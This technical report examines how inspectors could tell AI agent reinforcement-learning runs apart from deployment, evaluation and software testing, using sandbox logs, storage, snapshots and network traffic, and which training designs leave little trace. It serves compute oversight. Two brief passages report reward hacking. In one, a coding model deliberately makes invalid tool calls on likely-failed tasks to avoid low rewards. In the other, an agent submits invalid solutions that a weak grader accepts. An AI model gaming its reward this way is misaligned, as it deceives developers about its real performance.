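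A smaller test at Huawei had a similar result. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) started containers from 100 SWE-bench Verified images. When the servers loaded whole images, they downloaded 21.6 GB and wrote 65.6 GB to disk. Loading them in parts cut the download to 1.59 GB and the writes to 5.29 GB.

These reads can reveal a burst of sandboxes with different environments, but not what the sandboxes are for. DeepSeek's test, for example, used an evaluation workload. Repeated use is harder to see than first use because a server may keep the parts it has already fetched and not request them again.

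### Trajectories are small but informative

For each token in an attempt, the training software typically stores a number identifying the token and the probability the model gave it. At four bytes each, a training step with 512 attempts of the maximum length would need:

512 attempts × 32,768 tokens × 8 bytes ≈ 134 MB

DeepSeek's images for one week take up as much space as a million of these steps. *DyJR* (2026), a paper on reusing earlier attempts in training, supports this kind of arithmetic. It reports that the token IDs for 1,638 attempts of 8,192 tokens each took up about 0.05 GiB, which matches the expected four bytes per token.

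Even a complete training run produces little text. Du and colleagues trained a coding agent for 126 steps, with about 512 attempts per step. The average attempt grew from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens during training. At an average of 67,000 tokens per attempt, all the attempts would take up about 35 GB, as much as six of DeepSeek's Python images.

Some models need more data per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the model's many subnetworks, called experts. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon training system that records which experts handled each token so that the learner can use the same ones. If each token used eight experts in each of 40 layers, and recording each expert took one byte, the 134 MB step would grow to about 5.5 GB.

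Amazon's system also records a loss mask, which marks the tokens the model should learn from and excludes text that came from the environment, such as the output of a command. The stored probabilities let the learner calculate how much the model has changed since the attempt. Someone who only wants to measure the model's ability normally needs neither the mask nor the probabilities. Files that contain both, along with rewards for several attempts at each task, are strong evidence that a developer prepared the data for training, though they don't prove that the training took place. An inspector would have to see at least the names of the data fields to recognize these files. A plain transcript is much weaker evidence because an evaluation or a deployed agent can produce one too.

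Screenshots make trajectories much larger. In *AsyncWebRL*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained web agents whose attempts can each include tens of high-resolution screenshots. With 20 screenshots per attempt, at an assumed 1 MB each, 512 attempts would produce about 10 GB of screenshots, or 76 times as much data as the text.

*OS-Wizard* (2026) gives file counts for training data from 13 specialized desktop applications. The data includes 10,919 trajectories but only 36,226 different screenshots, fewer than four per trajectory. The training examples refer to screenshots about 173,000 times, so each screenshot appears nearly five times on average. Counting image files would considerably underestimate how much the developer used them.

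Many trajectories may never reach a disk. Bai and colleagues found that screenshots could overfill a training system's shared memory, forcing the software to write the excess to disk and slowing training. Their system avoids this by keeping the images out of shared memory and passing only references to them. *MOLT* (2026) describes a training framework that holds text, probabilities and images in the memory of the machine that produced them until the learner collects them.

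Developers don't appear to publish how many days they keep trajectories. The learner may need them only briefly, since Du and colleagues used only attempts produced by a model at most one version old. Methods that reuse older attempts usually limit how many they keep. *DyJR* keeps at most 1,638, which would be about three steps' worth at 512 attempts per step.

Developers have other reasons to keep trajectories, such as finding out why a run failed or training another model later. Du and colleagues compared attempts from the beginning and end of their runs, which required keeping at least some of them until the run ended. But in one of their main runs, they had not kept the transcripts from before the first update, so missing trajectories are poor evidence that no training took place.

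### Snapshots of unfinished work

A snapshot saves a sandbox's files, and sometimes its memory, so that a sandbox can later continue from the same point. DeepSeek saves snapshots when it pauses microVMs during an interruption. Developers also use snapshots to start attempts.

Preparing an environment once and copying it is often faster than preparing it for every attempt. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes saving a prepared environment and restoring it for each attempt. Amazon does something similar. Chang and colleagues saved a snapshot for every coding task before training began, so a new sandbox could start in seconds.

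Snapshots can also split one attempt into several. The system in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), which trains agents to use graphical interfaces, saves the running browser between two actions so that several attempts can continue from that point without repeating the earlier steps. This helps training by letting a developer compare the results of different choices in the same situation.

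DeepSeek also uses snapshots to build new environments. Its agents install what a task needs in a sandbox and save the result. These agents use separate accounts from the agents that later attempt the tasks.

The times at which a system saves and restores snapshots can help distinguish these uses:

| Saved | Restored | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before any attempt | Many times, often in groups | Starting attempts for training or evaluation |
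| Partway through an attempt | Several times | Trying different continuations |
| Partway through many attempts at once | Once each | Pausing a job |
| Partway through an attempt | Rarely, after something goes wrong | Undoing a mistake |
| At the end of a long session | Later, by another account | Building a new environment |

Repeated continuations from the middle of an attempt are stronger evidence of training than the other patterns. They are not conclusive, because a deployed agent could try several approaches to a difficult problem and keep the best. The absence of snapshots proves little, because some coding agents, as *DeltaBox* notes, return to an earlier state by resetting the code with Git, the standard version-control program.

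### Does variety indicate a general agent?

Amazon's training offers some support for the idea that varied environments indicate an attempt to build a general agent. To teach their model to use unfamiliar tools, Chang and colleagues started with 10,000 tasks in about 1,000 synthetic environments. Each environment had a database and roughly 35 tools, and one imitated a music-streaming service. They removed tasks that were faulty, too easy or too hard and trained on the remaining 2,000 or so. The model's score rose by 7.8 percentage points on a test using 36 real tool servers and by 9.8 points on a simulated retail customer-service test. Variety can therefore produce skills that carry over to new tasks, which gives developers a reason to pay for it.

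Many collections are varied for reasons other than training. An evaluation suite needs different tasks to measure different abilities, and an archive of open-source software can contain thousands of unrelated programs that no agent uses. DeepSeek's corpus served both training and evaluation, so we can't attribute its size and variety to a single model.

The number of images is also a bad measure of variety. SWE-Gym has 2,400 images, but they come from just 11 code repositories. Training can also be varied with few stored images, because an agent that visits live websites doesn't need a stored copy of each one. Bai and colleagues, for example, used about 290,000 tasks on 128,000 real websites.

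A better approach would be to group images by the repository or application they contain, then weight each group by how much a particular training job used it. Ecologists do something similar when they measure the diversity of species:

effective number of groups = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the job's sandboxes that used the first group, and so on. Ten groups with equal shares give an effective number of 10. If one group has 91% of the sandboxes and nine others have 1% each, the effective number is only 1.2. Using this measure would prevent a few unusual environments from making a specialized training run look general.

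The measurement should cover all of a model's training. Amazon trained its model on general tool use, coding and web search in three separate stages. An inspector who saw only the coding stage would probably underestimate the range of tasks the finished agent was meant to handle.

### What an inspector can learn without opening files

File sizes and creation times can help inspectors check a developer's declaration. If a company says it trained on 4,000 coding tasks and saved a snapshot for each, an inspector should find about 4,000 snapshots. Access records can show how many the company used. Amazon trained on about 4,000 coding tasks but had 10,000 more available. If it had prepared a snapshot for every task, an inspector who only counted files would have thought the run was more than three times as varied as it was.

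Repeated requests for the same images may be even more useful. Du and colleagues went through their 2,699 training tasks three times in 126 steps, so each task came up about once every 42 steps. They also evaluated one of their agents 26 times on the same 500 tasks, or about once every five steps. A complete record of image requests could show the system working gradually through a large set of images and requesting all of a smaller set at regular intervals. Together, these patterns would suggest a training run with periodic evaluation. Nobody appears to have tested this, and copies of images on local servers could hide many of the repeats.

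The inspector would need the storage system's request log for this. File access times are too coarse, because Linux by default updates them at most about once a day for a file that hasn't changed.

File sizes can also be misleading. One of DeepSeek's agents ran "yes", a command that prints the same line until someone stops it, and the saved output grew to tens of gigabytes. That file could have been as large as all the text from Du and colleagues' run.

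Saved copies of the model are a more direct sign of training than any of these files. Amazon's model has 106 billion parameters, so one copy is about 212 GB at two bytes per parameter. New files of that size, saved at regular intervals, would suggest that the weights were changing. Other kinds of training produce the same pattern, so the inspector would still need the environment records to link the files to agent training.

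## Telling training from deployed agents, evaluation and software testing

Most of the patterns described so far also occur when no model is being trained. Companies run agents for customers in the same kinds of sandboxes, often on the same servers. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a platform that runs both the cloud agents for customers of its coding tool and the sandboxes in which Cursor trains its own model, Composer. Each cluster on that platform can manage hundreds of thousands of sandboxes and start more than 500 a second. A monitor could tell from this scale that Cursor runs many agents, but not how many of them are in training.

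Companies that rent out sandboxes also serve both training and deployed agents. According to a promotional post by the investment firm Amplify Partners, Modal runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once for coding products, background agents and reinforcement learning. One major AI lab uses about 100,000 at once for reinforcement learning and wants to reach a million.

Amazon's researchers first trained on AgentCore Code Interpreter, part of Amazon's platform for hosting agents. Yan and colleagues report that by default it allowed 1,000 sessions at once and 30 requests a second to stop sessions. When many Python and mathematics attempts ended together, stop requests reached about 117 a second and some attempts timed out. If the defaults reflect what ordinary customers need, training produces considerably larger bursts of requests than deployed use.

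### Deployed coding and browsing agents

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed one day of records from three deployed applications: a coding agent with 35,037 sessions, a search assistant with 141,376 and a general office assistant with 2,386. Assuming the coding sessions lasted an hour on average, about 1,460 would have been open at a time, close to the 1,728 attempts in progress across Amazon's 27 simultaneous training runs.

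The median coding session ran the model or its tools for only 20% of its lifetime. The rest of the time, it waited for a person to approve something or give a new instruction, or for another agent to finish. Most of these pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, though some lasted overnight, and the sandbox stayed allocated throughout. If tools took the same share of active time as in Amazon's training (9% to 26%), the sandbox was busy for 2% to 5% of the session.

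Sandboxes in training are also idle most of the time, so a high idle share is no help. The lengths of the gaps are more useful. In training, the next command normally arrives when the model has finished writing it, whereas a person may be in a meeting or asleep. A monitor could calculate

long-gap share = gaps longer than one minute / all gaps between commands

and compare it across jobs. Training can produce long gaps too, for example when the developer pauses a job, but then many sandboxes wait at the same time. Users' pauses should be largely independent of one another.

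Other measurements confirm that deployed agents leave their processors mostly idle, but they don't provide a threshold for telling these agents from training. *Held While Waiting* (2026) recorded 3,549 steps by agents working through a public benchmark. In the steps run on Amazon's agent platform, computation took 0.2% to 1.5% of the time and waiting for the model took the rest. The true share of computation is higher, because the measurement counted some of the agent program's own work as waiting. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found spiky processor use in more than 100 sandboxes on a commercial platform. In its controlled tests, processors were idle more than 80% of the time, which is within the range for Amazon's training.

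Long gaps may become rarer in deployed use as people hand over longer tasks, because an agent working on its own doesn't have to wait for anyone until it finishes. *Tide* (2026) points out that hosted agents let a user start many tasks at once and leave each one running for hours. Cursor says that agents working on their own in cloud sandboxes now create more than 30% of the code changes it merges.

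Browsing agents need a separate baseline for sandbox idle time. In a controlled test on five web tasks, Chang, Zhou and colleagues found that the model accounted for 47% of the time when it read only a text outline of each page, and 62% when it also received the page's code and a screenshot. The browser was therefore working for much of the remaining time. A monitor who expected every agent's sandbox to be idle three-quarters of the time could overlook browsing agents, whether or not they were in training.

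A monitor can't treat steady activity over a weekend as a sign of training, because the evidence that deployed agents do less work on weekends is weak. Amplifying, a website that tracks coding agents, counts the pull requests (proposed code changes) that they submit to public projects. From May 11 to October 31, 2026, it counted 2.3% fewer on a weekend day than on a weekday. GitHub Copilot's agent submitted 22% fewer, while Anthropic's Claude Code submitted 0.9% more. An earlier version of Amplifying's page, with data to August 26, showed a 10.5% drop for Claude Code, and its figures for six agents add up to a drop of about 11%. These counts leave out private projects, so sandbox use inside companies could follow the working week more closely.

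The software in the sandbox isn't enough to distinguish training from other uses either, because developers want a model to train with the tools it will use later. Cursor, for example, trains Composer with nearly the same tools as its product and keeps a copy of the product's server software for this purpose. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a system that lets an unmodified production agent take part in training. But the system labels each request to the model with its origin, which could help a monitor who has access to those requests.

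### Software tests, crawlers and batch jobs

Software companies commonly test each proposed change to their code automatically. A server starts a new container, builds the program, runs the tests and deletes the container. One change can start many containers at once, often from the same image, so the log has both bursts and repetition. But because no model decides what happens next, each container should work fairly steadily from start to finish. In this it resembles a grading sandbox, except that no agent's sandbox runs before it.

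Some software testing uses the same container images as agent training. Before Tencent adopted gVisor widely, Tan and colleagues compared it with an ordinary container runtime on 74,379 test cases, which took at least 149,000 test runs. The cases came from ten collections used to train and evaluate coding agents, including 38,513 from SWE-smith. They then used AI tools to analyse thousands of cases where the results differed. A monitor who recognized the images could easily have mistaken this project for a training run.

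Amazon does something similar on a smaller scale. Before training, its software checks that each task's known solution passes the tests and that an empty solution fails. These checks take four to eight minutes of sandbox time per task and involve no agent, but they are a sign that training may be about to begin.

Tan and colleagues also uncovered a bug in gVisor that caused a terminal program in each agent's container to use 96.6% of a processor core while doing nothing useful. In an ordinary container, the same program used almost none. Until the engineers fixed the bug, anyone measuring idleness by processor use would have concluded that these agents never waited for a model.

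A deployed agent and an automated test system can together look like a paired agent sandbox and grading sandbox. When a coding agent submits a pull request, the project's test system may start a container within seconds. This container and the agent's container will often have different images, because the agent's platform and the test system are separate products, but the images could match if one company runs both.

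A web crawler downloads pages from many sites, and a batch job applies the same processing to a large collection of files. Both can start thousands of containers together. A batch job should keep its processors busy, while a crawler often waits for websites to respond. Neither needs a model's answer before each step, so their containers should lack the repeated exchanges with accelerators that an agent's sandbox has. A batch job that uses a model to label documents may send one request per document, but it doesn't build up a history over dozens of turns.

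Repeated visits to the same pages don't distinguish training from a crawler or a deployed agent. Unrelated users often want the same information. In the search assistant's records, 27% of the distinct queries occurred more than once, and these made up 67% of all searches. In the office assistant's records, 24% of the web addresses accounted for 64% of the downloads.

### Agents that build environments

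DeepSeek's environment-building agents are harder to recognize because they really are agents and use the same servers as training and evaluation. Huang and colleagues don't report how many sandboxes these agents use, but we can estimate a rough limit. The platform used about 156,000 task workspaces in one week. Even if agents had built all of these that week, in one session each, those sessions would account for less than 1% of the 21 million sandboxes that one unit runs in a week. Failed attempts and quality checks would raise the share.

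Sessions in which agents build environments end with a snapshot, and there is little reason to repeat the same session eight times. DeepSeek gives these agents separate accounts, which would make them easy to exclude if the monitor can trust the account records. Their work is still worth noting, because a developer who builds thousands of new environments probably intends to train or evaluate an agent in them.

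### How the workloads compare

In the table, M means someone has measured or reported the feature, I means it is inferred from how the work is done, and U means unknown. M* marks DeepSeek's figures that combine training and evaluation. Each M comes from one or two companies, so it is an example rather than a typical value. A monitor would need measurements from the data center being monitored to fill in the unknown cells and check the inferred ones.

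| Feature | Agent training | Deployed agents | Evaluation | Environment building | Software testing | Crawling and batch jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 11,858 sandboxes at once at Amazon (M) | 35,037 coding sessions in a day (M) | Up to 32,000 sandboxes per job (M*) | U | 74,379 cases in one comparison (M) | U |
| Bursts of starts | Peak of 132 a second, average 1.8 (M) | Small, because users arrive separately (I) | Thousands together (M*) | U | Groups after a code change (I) | Many at the start of a job (I) |
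| Lifetime | Median 17 minutes for containers (M*) | Up to hours, some overnight (M) | Median 17 minutes for containers (M*) | U | Length of the tests (I) | U |
| Idle time | 74–91%, waiting for the model (M) | Median 80% with neither model nor tools running (M) | Like training (I) | High (I) | Low (I) | Low for batch jobs, higher for crawlers (I) |
| Attempts at one task | Eight at Amazon (M) | Usually one (I) | Several at Cursor (M) | Usually one (I) | Two per case at Tencent (M) | One (I) |
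| Grading | 1.4–1.6 grading sandboxes per agent's sandbox at Amazon (M) | Mostly by the user (I) | After every attempt (I) | Quality check before use (M) | Tests are the whole job (I) | None (I) |
| Rhythm | Weight updates, about six minutes apart in Alibaba's test (M) | Users' activity, with 2–11% fewer pull requests at weekends (M) | New model versions, every five steps at Huawei (M) | U | Programmers' changes (I) | Operator's schedule (I) |
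| Return to the same tasks | Three passes at Huawei, none at Cursor (M) | Rare (I) | 26 times at Huawei (M) | Rare (I) | Same tests, but no model (I) | Same pages, but no model (I) |

The first four rows are weak evidence of training, because deployed agents or evaluations match it on nearly all of them. The last four are stronger evidence, but none is sufficient by itself.

Several simultaneous attempts at one task are rare in ordinary use. A customer might ask three agents to fix the same bug and keep the best result, but thousands of customers won't all choose the same number. If nearly every task in a log has exactly eight attempts, that suggests the software running them uses a fixed group size. Both GRPO training and evaluations that repeat each task to get a more reliable score can produce this pattern.

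If every attempt is followed by grading, the agent is also unlikely to be deployed. A customer's bug usually has no hidden tests with a known answer, and the customer decides whether the repair is good enough. A deployed agent may run tests itself, but it continues working afterwards.

Sandbox activity that changes with weight updates, such as activity dropping across sandboxes at once whenever new weights arrive, is stronger evidence of training because users don't know when an update happens. A monitor needs records from both the accelerators and the sandboxes to find this pattern. Systems that replace weights without a noticeable pause may not produce it.

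Repeated returns to the same tasks are an ambiguous sign of training. Amazon's training runs each used only 24 to 88 task images and returned to them constantly. Cursor, by contrast, makes several attempts at a prompt, updates the model and never trains on that prompt again. A monitor who required repeated returns would miss Cursor's training and could instead flag its evaluations, which use the same tasks for each new version of the model.

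### Why evaluation is the hardest case

Suppose a developer has a model attempt 500 tasks eight times each and grades all 4,000 results. The developer can then average the grades to get a benchmark score, or calculate advantages from them and update the model. Every sandbox may have closed by then, and the sandbox records would be identical in both cases. This follows from Huang and colleagues' description of evaluation, which differs from training only in how the trajectories are used.

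A monitor can't tell training from evaluation by the tasks alone. Most developers use SWE-bench Verified to test coding agents, but Yan and colleagues' 122 production training runs all used it, so sandboxes with its images could belong to either.

A longer record provides some hints, because sandboxes in training runs like Huawei's and Cursor's should gradually stay open longer. The average attempt in Huawei's run roughly doubled in length as the model changed. Cursor gives harder tasks more weight in the later stages of training, judging difficulty partly by how many turns the attempts take. An evaluation of a finished model should have no such trend, but evaluations of successive versions could, because the model changes between them.

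Records of weight copies help more, but an evaluation can also receive new weights. When Cursor evaluates a version of its model during training, its system assigns GPUs to the evaluation and copies the weights to them, sometimes from another region. The timing of the copies should differ between training and evaluation. The weights should stay the same until an evaluation ends, because a benchmark score is hard to interpret if the model changes halfway through. By contrast, Cursor's training system can replace the weights during an attempt.

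Combining weight copies with the choice of tasks gives the following guide, which nobody has tested:

| Weights on the generation accelerators | Tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change while attempts are running | Any | Training |
| Change between rounds of attempts | Mostly new in each round | Training |
| Change between rounds of attempts | The same in each round | Evaluation of successive versions, or training on a small set of tasks |
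| Stay the same | Any | Evaluation of a finished model, or collection of data for later training |

Evaluation of successive versions of a model is indirect evidence of training, since something must be producing the new weights. But the training could be in another building, and it need not involve agents. For example, a developer might use agent tasks to check a model during pre-training.

The most direct way to identify training is to check whether a learner used the trajectories. At Alibaba, the learner collects finished trajectories from a buffer, so a log of its reads would show which ones it received. The log should identify each trajectory, the batch it joined and the version of the weights produced by training on that batch. An evaluation's trajectories would go to a scoring program, and no learner would read them.

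During a training run, Cursor's system saves groups of finished attempts, with their advantages and the version of the model that produced them, so the learner can continue after a crash without repeating those attempts. An evaluation doesn't need advantages, so an inspector who found these files and a learner active at the same time would have strong evidence of training.

Account records could make the search easier. DeepSeek's platform assigns management requests to an account and a project, and counts running sandboxes by user and by task. If the developer keeps evaluation and training in separate projects, a monitor can start with that division and check it against the accelerators' records. No learner should be reading the results of a project declared as evaluation.

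### When customers' sessions become training data

The distinction between deployed and training agents disappears when a company trains on its customers' sessions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor does this with Composer. A Daily Dose of DS course on reinforcement learning dates the post to March 2026. Cursor's usual simulated environments reproduce a programmer's computer well but the programmer badly, and training on real sessions avoids having to simulate either.

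Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from customers' sessions with the current version of the model. Software converts customers' responses, such as keeping the model's edits or sending a dissatisfied reply, into rewards. The learner then adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor tests the new version on its evaluation tasks and releases it unless there is a serious decline. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

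In a comparison on live users, this training increased the share of edits that stayed in the customers' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. Cursor initially discarded sessions with invalid tool calls, so Composer also learned to make invalid calls on purpose in tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a low reward.

The sandbox records of these sessions would look like those of any deployed agent. They would include pauses while people think, and the training would not need groups of eight or grading sandboxes. A monitor applying the tests above would classify the sessions as ordinary use, even though they serve as the rollout for a training run.

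Training would still leave signs elsewhere. In every cycle, a learner would run backward passes, a burst of evaluation on familiar tasks would follow, and new weights would then go to the accelerators that serve customers. At one release every five hours, this could happen almost five times a day. The interval can be shorter than five hours. Cursor reported that its earlier system for training a code-completion model took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step. By comparison, a run with Alibaba's six-minute test cycle would update its weights more than 230 times a day.

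The monitor would also want to know whether data flows from the product's logs to the learner. The volume of this flow does not distinguish it from other traffic, because a billion tokens of text take up only about 4 GB.

This kind of training also complicates compute accounting. The same text generation serves paying customers and supplies the training data, so a rule that counted all of it as training would include most of the company's service.

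A monitor also cannot always classify a session while it is happening. Cursor trains on its data within hours, so that the data comes from a model close to the current version, but another company could store transcripts and decide months later to train on them. By then the sandboxes would be gone, and their records would be the same as if the transcripts had never been used for training.

Some sessions used for training never use a sandbox in the developer's data center. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) is a research framework that trains personal agents from users' replies and corrections while the agents run on the users' own devices. The data center receives the conversations and updates the model, so its records would contain evidence of a learner and inference, but not of an environment.

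## When agent training leaves little trace

Several agent training designs leave few sandbox records in a data center. One is to train agents on users' own devices. Developers adopt these designs for ordinary engineering reasons, such as to avoid building thousands of container images. Each design weakens some of the monitor's three kinds of record (sandbox logs, network traffic and stored files) and leaves others intact. Published results on the resulting agents' capabilities give some idea of how much important training a monitor would miss.

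### Environments simulated by a language model

A language model can replace a sandbox. The agent writes a command, and a second model, the simulator, predicts what a real computer would return. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning that gets all its feedback from a simulator. *EnvACE* (2026) instead trains the agent's own model to produce the environment's responses as part of each attempt.

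*SWE-World* (Sun, Song et al., 2026) simulates only part of the environment. Its coding agents browse and edit files in a simple real workspace, because these operations take little compute and a simulator might output files that don't exist. When the agent runs a program, one model predicts the output and error messages. At the end of the attempt, another model predicts which of the project's tests would pass, which sets the reward. Both simulators are given the correct solution, but the agent isn't. This design needs no grading sandboxes and no images with each project's software installed.

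A simulator usually has to learn from real environments first. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on about 26,000 command results and 21,000 test results from real containers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, used more than 10 million recorded interactions, some from virtual machines running Ubuntu, macOS and Android, for a simulator of seven kinds of environment. A developer that builds a simulator may therefore leave a large sandbox trace beforehand, but one that uses another company's simulator would not.

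Agents trained with simulators do improve on tests in real environments. The scores below are out of 100:

| Study and agent size | Test | Before | After simulated training | After real training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-AgentWorld*, 35 billion parameters | WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 34.0 | 50.3 | 45.6 |
| Same, 397 billion | WideSearch | 70.1 | 74.0 | Not reported |
| Same, 35 billion | Tool Decathlon (tasks using 32 applications) | 32.4 | 36.1 | Not reported |
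| Same, 35 billion | QwenClawBench (personal-assistant tasks) | 47.9 | 55.0 | Not reported |
| Sun and colleagues, 32 billion, imitating recorded attempts | SWE-bench Verified | 6.2 | 52.2 | 51.4 |
| Same, reinforcement learning | SWE-bench Verified | 52.0 | 55.0 | Not reported |

(The two rows for Sun and colleagues come from separate experiments, so the 52.2 and the 52.0 differ slightly.)

The WideSearch result is limited evidence that simulated search trains agents better than live search. The Qwen team told the simulator to return incomplete search results, so the agent had to learn to open full pages. The agent trained on a live search engine often found enough in the results and opened fewer pages over time. Simulation may have done better because it made the task harder, and the comparison covers only the first 60 training steps of one model. Without such instructions, simulated training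 on software tools slightly lowered the Tool Decathlon score, from 32.4 to 31.5. Training against a live search engine may not need many sandboxes, so simulating the search engine would mostly remove internet traffic.

For coding, the 0.8-point difference between simulated and real feedback amounts to four of the test's 500 tasks, and it applies only to training by imitation. Nobody trained a matching agent by reinforcement learning in real containers, so it is unknown whether using simulators at that stage made the agent perform any worse.

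There are signs that simulated feedback and grading may be less reliable than real feedback and tests. MiniMax-M2.1, an existing model, solved 68.4% of the tasks with real feedback but 60.2% with Sun and colleagues' best simulator. Their best grading model gave the same verdict as the real tests 77% of the time. When they used a grading model that didn't reason before giving its verdict, the agent learned to submit short, invalid solutions that the grader accepted.

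Simulation is also expensive because it moves work from ordinary processors to accelerators. Amazon's sandboxes cost at most 4% as much as its GPUs, so a simulator would cost more than the sandboxes if it needed more than one extra GPU for every 25 in the run. In the personal-assistant experiment, the simulator had 11 times as many parameters as the agent. The Qwen team says its simulator is meant to create environments that are hard to build or deliberately difficult, and is "Not for Cost Reduction".

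With full simulation, the sandbox logs would be empty. In Sun and colleagues' version, a monitor could still find the light workspaces but no grading sandboxes. Storage would contain far fewer environment images, though any saved trajectories and copies of the model would remain.

Network traffic is the evidence least affected when a model simulates the agent's environment. The agent's accelerators still need new weights, and they still exchange short messages over dozens of turns, now with another group of accelerators. Sun and colleagues run their simulators as separate inference services and don't update them during the agent's training, so only one of the two groups would regularly receive new weights. A monitor could look for this combination of messages and one-sided weight updates, but nobody appears to have tested it. If the agent's own model produces the environment's responses,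 the exchange between the two groups also disappears, and the run would resemble reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

Most of this evidence comes from models with 4 to 35 billion parameters. The one result for a much larger model, with 397 billion, is a gain of 3.9 points on a single test.

### Sandboxes without containers

SWE-MiniSandbox, in which Yuan and colleagues replaced container images with small Python environments, still runs real commands. It gives each attempt its own terminal session and private directory, and uses standard Linux features to hide the rest of the machine's files.

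This saves both storage and time. The environments for SWE-bench Verified take up 89 GB instead of 605 GB, and each takes about 24 seconds to prepare, compared with 89 seconds for a container.

The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved before and after reinforcement learning:

| Model | With containers | Without containers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 5.2 → 8.6 | 5.8 → 9.2 |
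| 7 billion | 7.8 → 12.4 | 7.0 → 11.8 |
| 7 billion, already trained on Claude's attempts | 13.4 → 16.4 | 13.4 → 16.8 |

The gains with and without containers differ by at most 0.4 points, or two tasks.

The developer gives up some safety and flexibility. Yuan and colleagues warn that their system is less suitable for untrusted or malicious code, and it can't run tasks that change the core of the operating system. They also kept only about 20,000 of the 50,000 SWE-smith tasks, because the others needed more than the default installation commands. With 256 sandboxes on one server, most of the savings in preparation time disappeared, and attempts took longer than they did with containers. Spreading the sandboxes over two servers solved this.

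A monitor would lose the container scheduler's log and the requests for container images. Yuan and colleagues ran the sandboxes on the GPU server itself, so commands didn't have to cross the network either. (Even ordinary containers can be hard to notice when a small fleet fits inside the GPU servers.)

Linux counts the processor time of every process, whether or not it runs in a container, so the short bursts of processor activity and the long waits should still be measurable. The monitor would have to work out which processes belong to the same attempt, perhaps from their private directories. In these experiments, 128 sandboxes ran at once, eight for each task, and that grouping should also be visible. Trajectories and saved models are unaffected, as are weight copies in a run with several GPU servers.

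NVIDIA's ProRL Agent has a related design. Many shared research clusters forbid Docker because it needs administrator privileges, so Zhang and colleagues start each container as an ordinary user's process. The cluster's scheduler could then record one long job where Kubernetes would have recorded thousands of sandboxes, so a monitor would again need records of individual processes.

There are no published results for either system at frontier scale. Yuan and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters and ran at most 320 sandboxes at once, and NVIDIA's largest model had 14 billion. Developers of the most capable models may also be unwilling to weaken isolation. DeepSeek, for instance, puts its containers inside virtual machines for extra protection.

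### Sandboxes in another data center

Renting cloud machines moves the sandbox records elsewhere but does not reduce them. DeepSeek rents only for busy periods. When its own servers are more than 80% full, the platform sends some new sandboxes to cloud machines. Huang and colleagues report that 200 such machines absorb about 30% of one unit's overflow at peak times.

A task can run in the cloud only if DeepSeek has already copied the task's files there. The company keeps 30 TB of files in the cloud, enough for 70% of its container tasks. Sending that much data over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take almost seven hours, so the copying could be easier to notice than the sandboxes' later traffic.

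A monitor with records only from DeepSeek's own servers would undercount sandboxes at the busiest times. A monitor at the gateway should still see every request, because the platform assigns a sandbox to a server only after the request arrives.

Amazon's experience with AgentCore shows why a large developer might stop renting sandboxes. The service had a default limit of 1,000 simultaneous sessions, and Yan and colleagues report that it also offered only one size of sandbox and didn't accept the team's own images. The team got some limits raised but eventually moved to its own cluster.

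Such limits don't rule out renting sandboxes for large runs. Amplify Partners reports that one of Modal's customers has run about 100,000 sandboxes at once. If that figure is right, the operation is much larger than any published experiment with simulators or container-free sandboxes.

If a developer rents all its sandboxes, an inspector in its data center will find no sandbox logs and few environment images. The learner, the generation accelerators and the weight copies between them are still there. Commands and their output cross the building's internet connection, where a monitor might separate them from other traffic more easily.

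The developer could also move text generation to the site that hosts the sandboxes. NVIDIA's system can already run attempts on different machines from the learner. The developer would then have to send new weights to that site, whereas keeping the model with the learner means sending every command from the developer's site. Either way, a training run that lasts for days would produce repeated traffic between the two sites.

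The company that rents out the sandboxes has the missing records. AgentCore, for example, must count each account's sessions to enforce its limits. Together with the developer's records, these counts could be as useful as logs from a single site. But an inspector would need both companies to cooperate, they might be in different countries, and a rule that covered only buildings with AI chips might not apply to the rental company.

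### Training on stored attempts

A developer can also train an agent by imitation, using supervised fine-tuning to make the model more likely to repeat the actions in recordings of successful attempts. The sandboxes that produced the recordings may have closed months before this training starts. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) reported that most language agents at the time learned from expert examples because reinforcement learning in real environments was so difficult. Several large developers have since described platforms for reinforcement learning, but imitation is still a common first stage.

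Imitating successful attempts can account for most of an agent's measured skill. Sun and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model on 5,700 such attempts, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.2% to about 52%. Reinforcement learning then added only three points. Part of the first gain may come from a change in agent software, because the 6.2% was measured with different software. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 25.6% after imitation and 30.0% after reinforcement learning.

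These agents were learning skills that other models already had. The example attempts came from GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, two models from other Chinese developers. In the same paper, MiniMax-M2.1, a newer version of MiniMax-M2, scored 68.4%, compared with 55.0% for the trained agent. Imitation is therefore a good way to catch up with a stronger model, but it is harder to surpass that model this way. A developer could have its own model attempt new tasks and train it on the best attempts, but each round would need more sandboxes, and the process would increasingly resemble reinforcement learning.

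Developers can also use stored data for reinforcement learning without running a sandbox. The Qwen team had a 35-billion-parameter model predict how an environment would respond to an action, and rewarded it based on how well its predictions matched recorded responses. The model used no tools during this training, but its scores rose on all seven agent tests, including from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-bench Verified and from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work.

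Supervised training on stored attempts leaves the least for a sandbox monitor to find:

- **Sandbox logs:** There are none from the training itself. Logs from the earlier collection would look like an evaluation or a deployed agent, because the weights weren't changing.
- **Network traffic:** The learner doesn't need to send new weights to generation accelerators. If it occupies several machines, they still exchange gradients, as in any other training.
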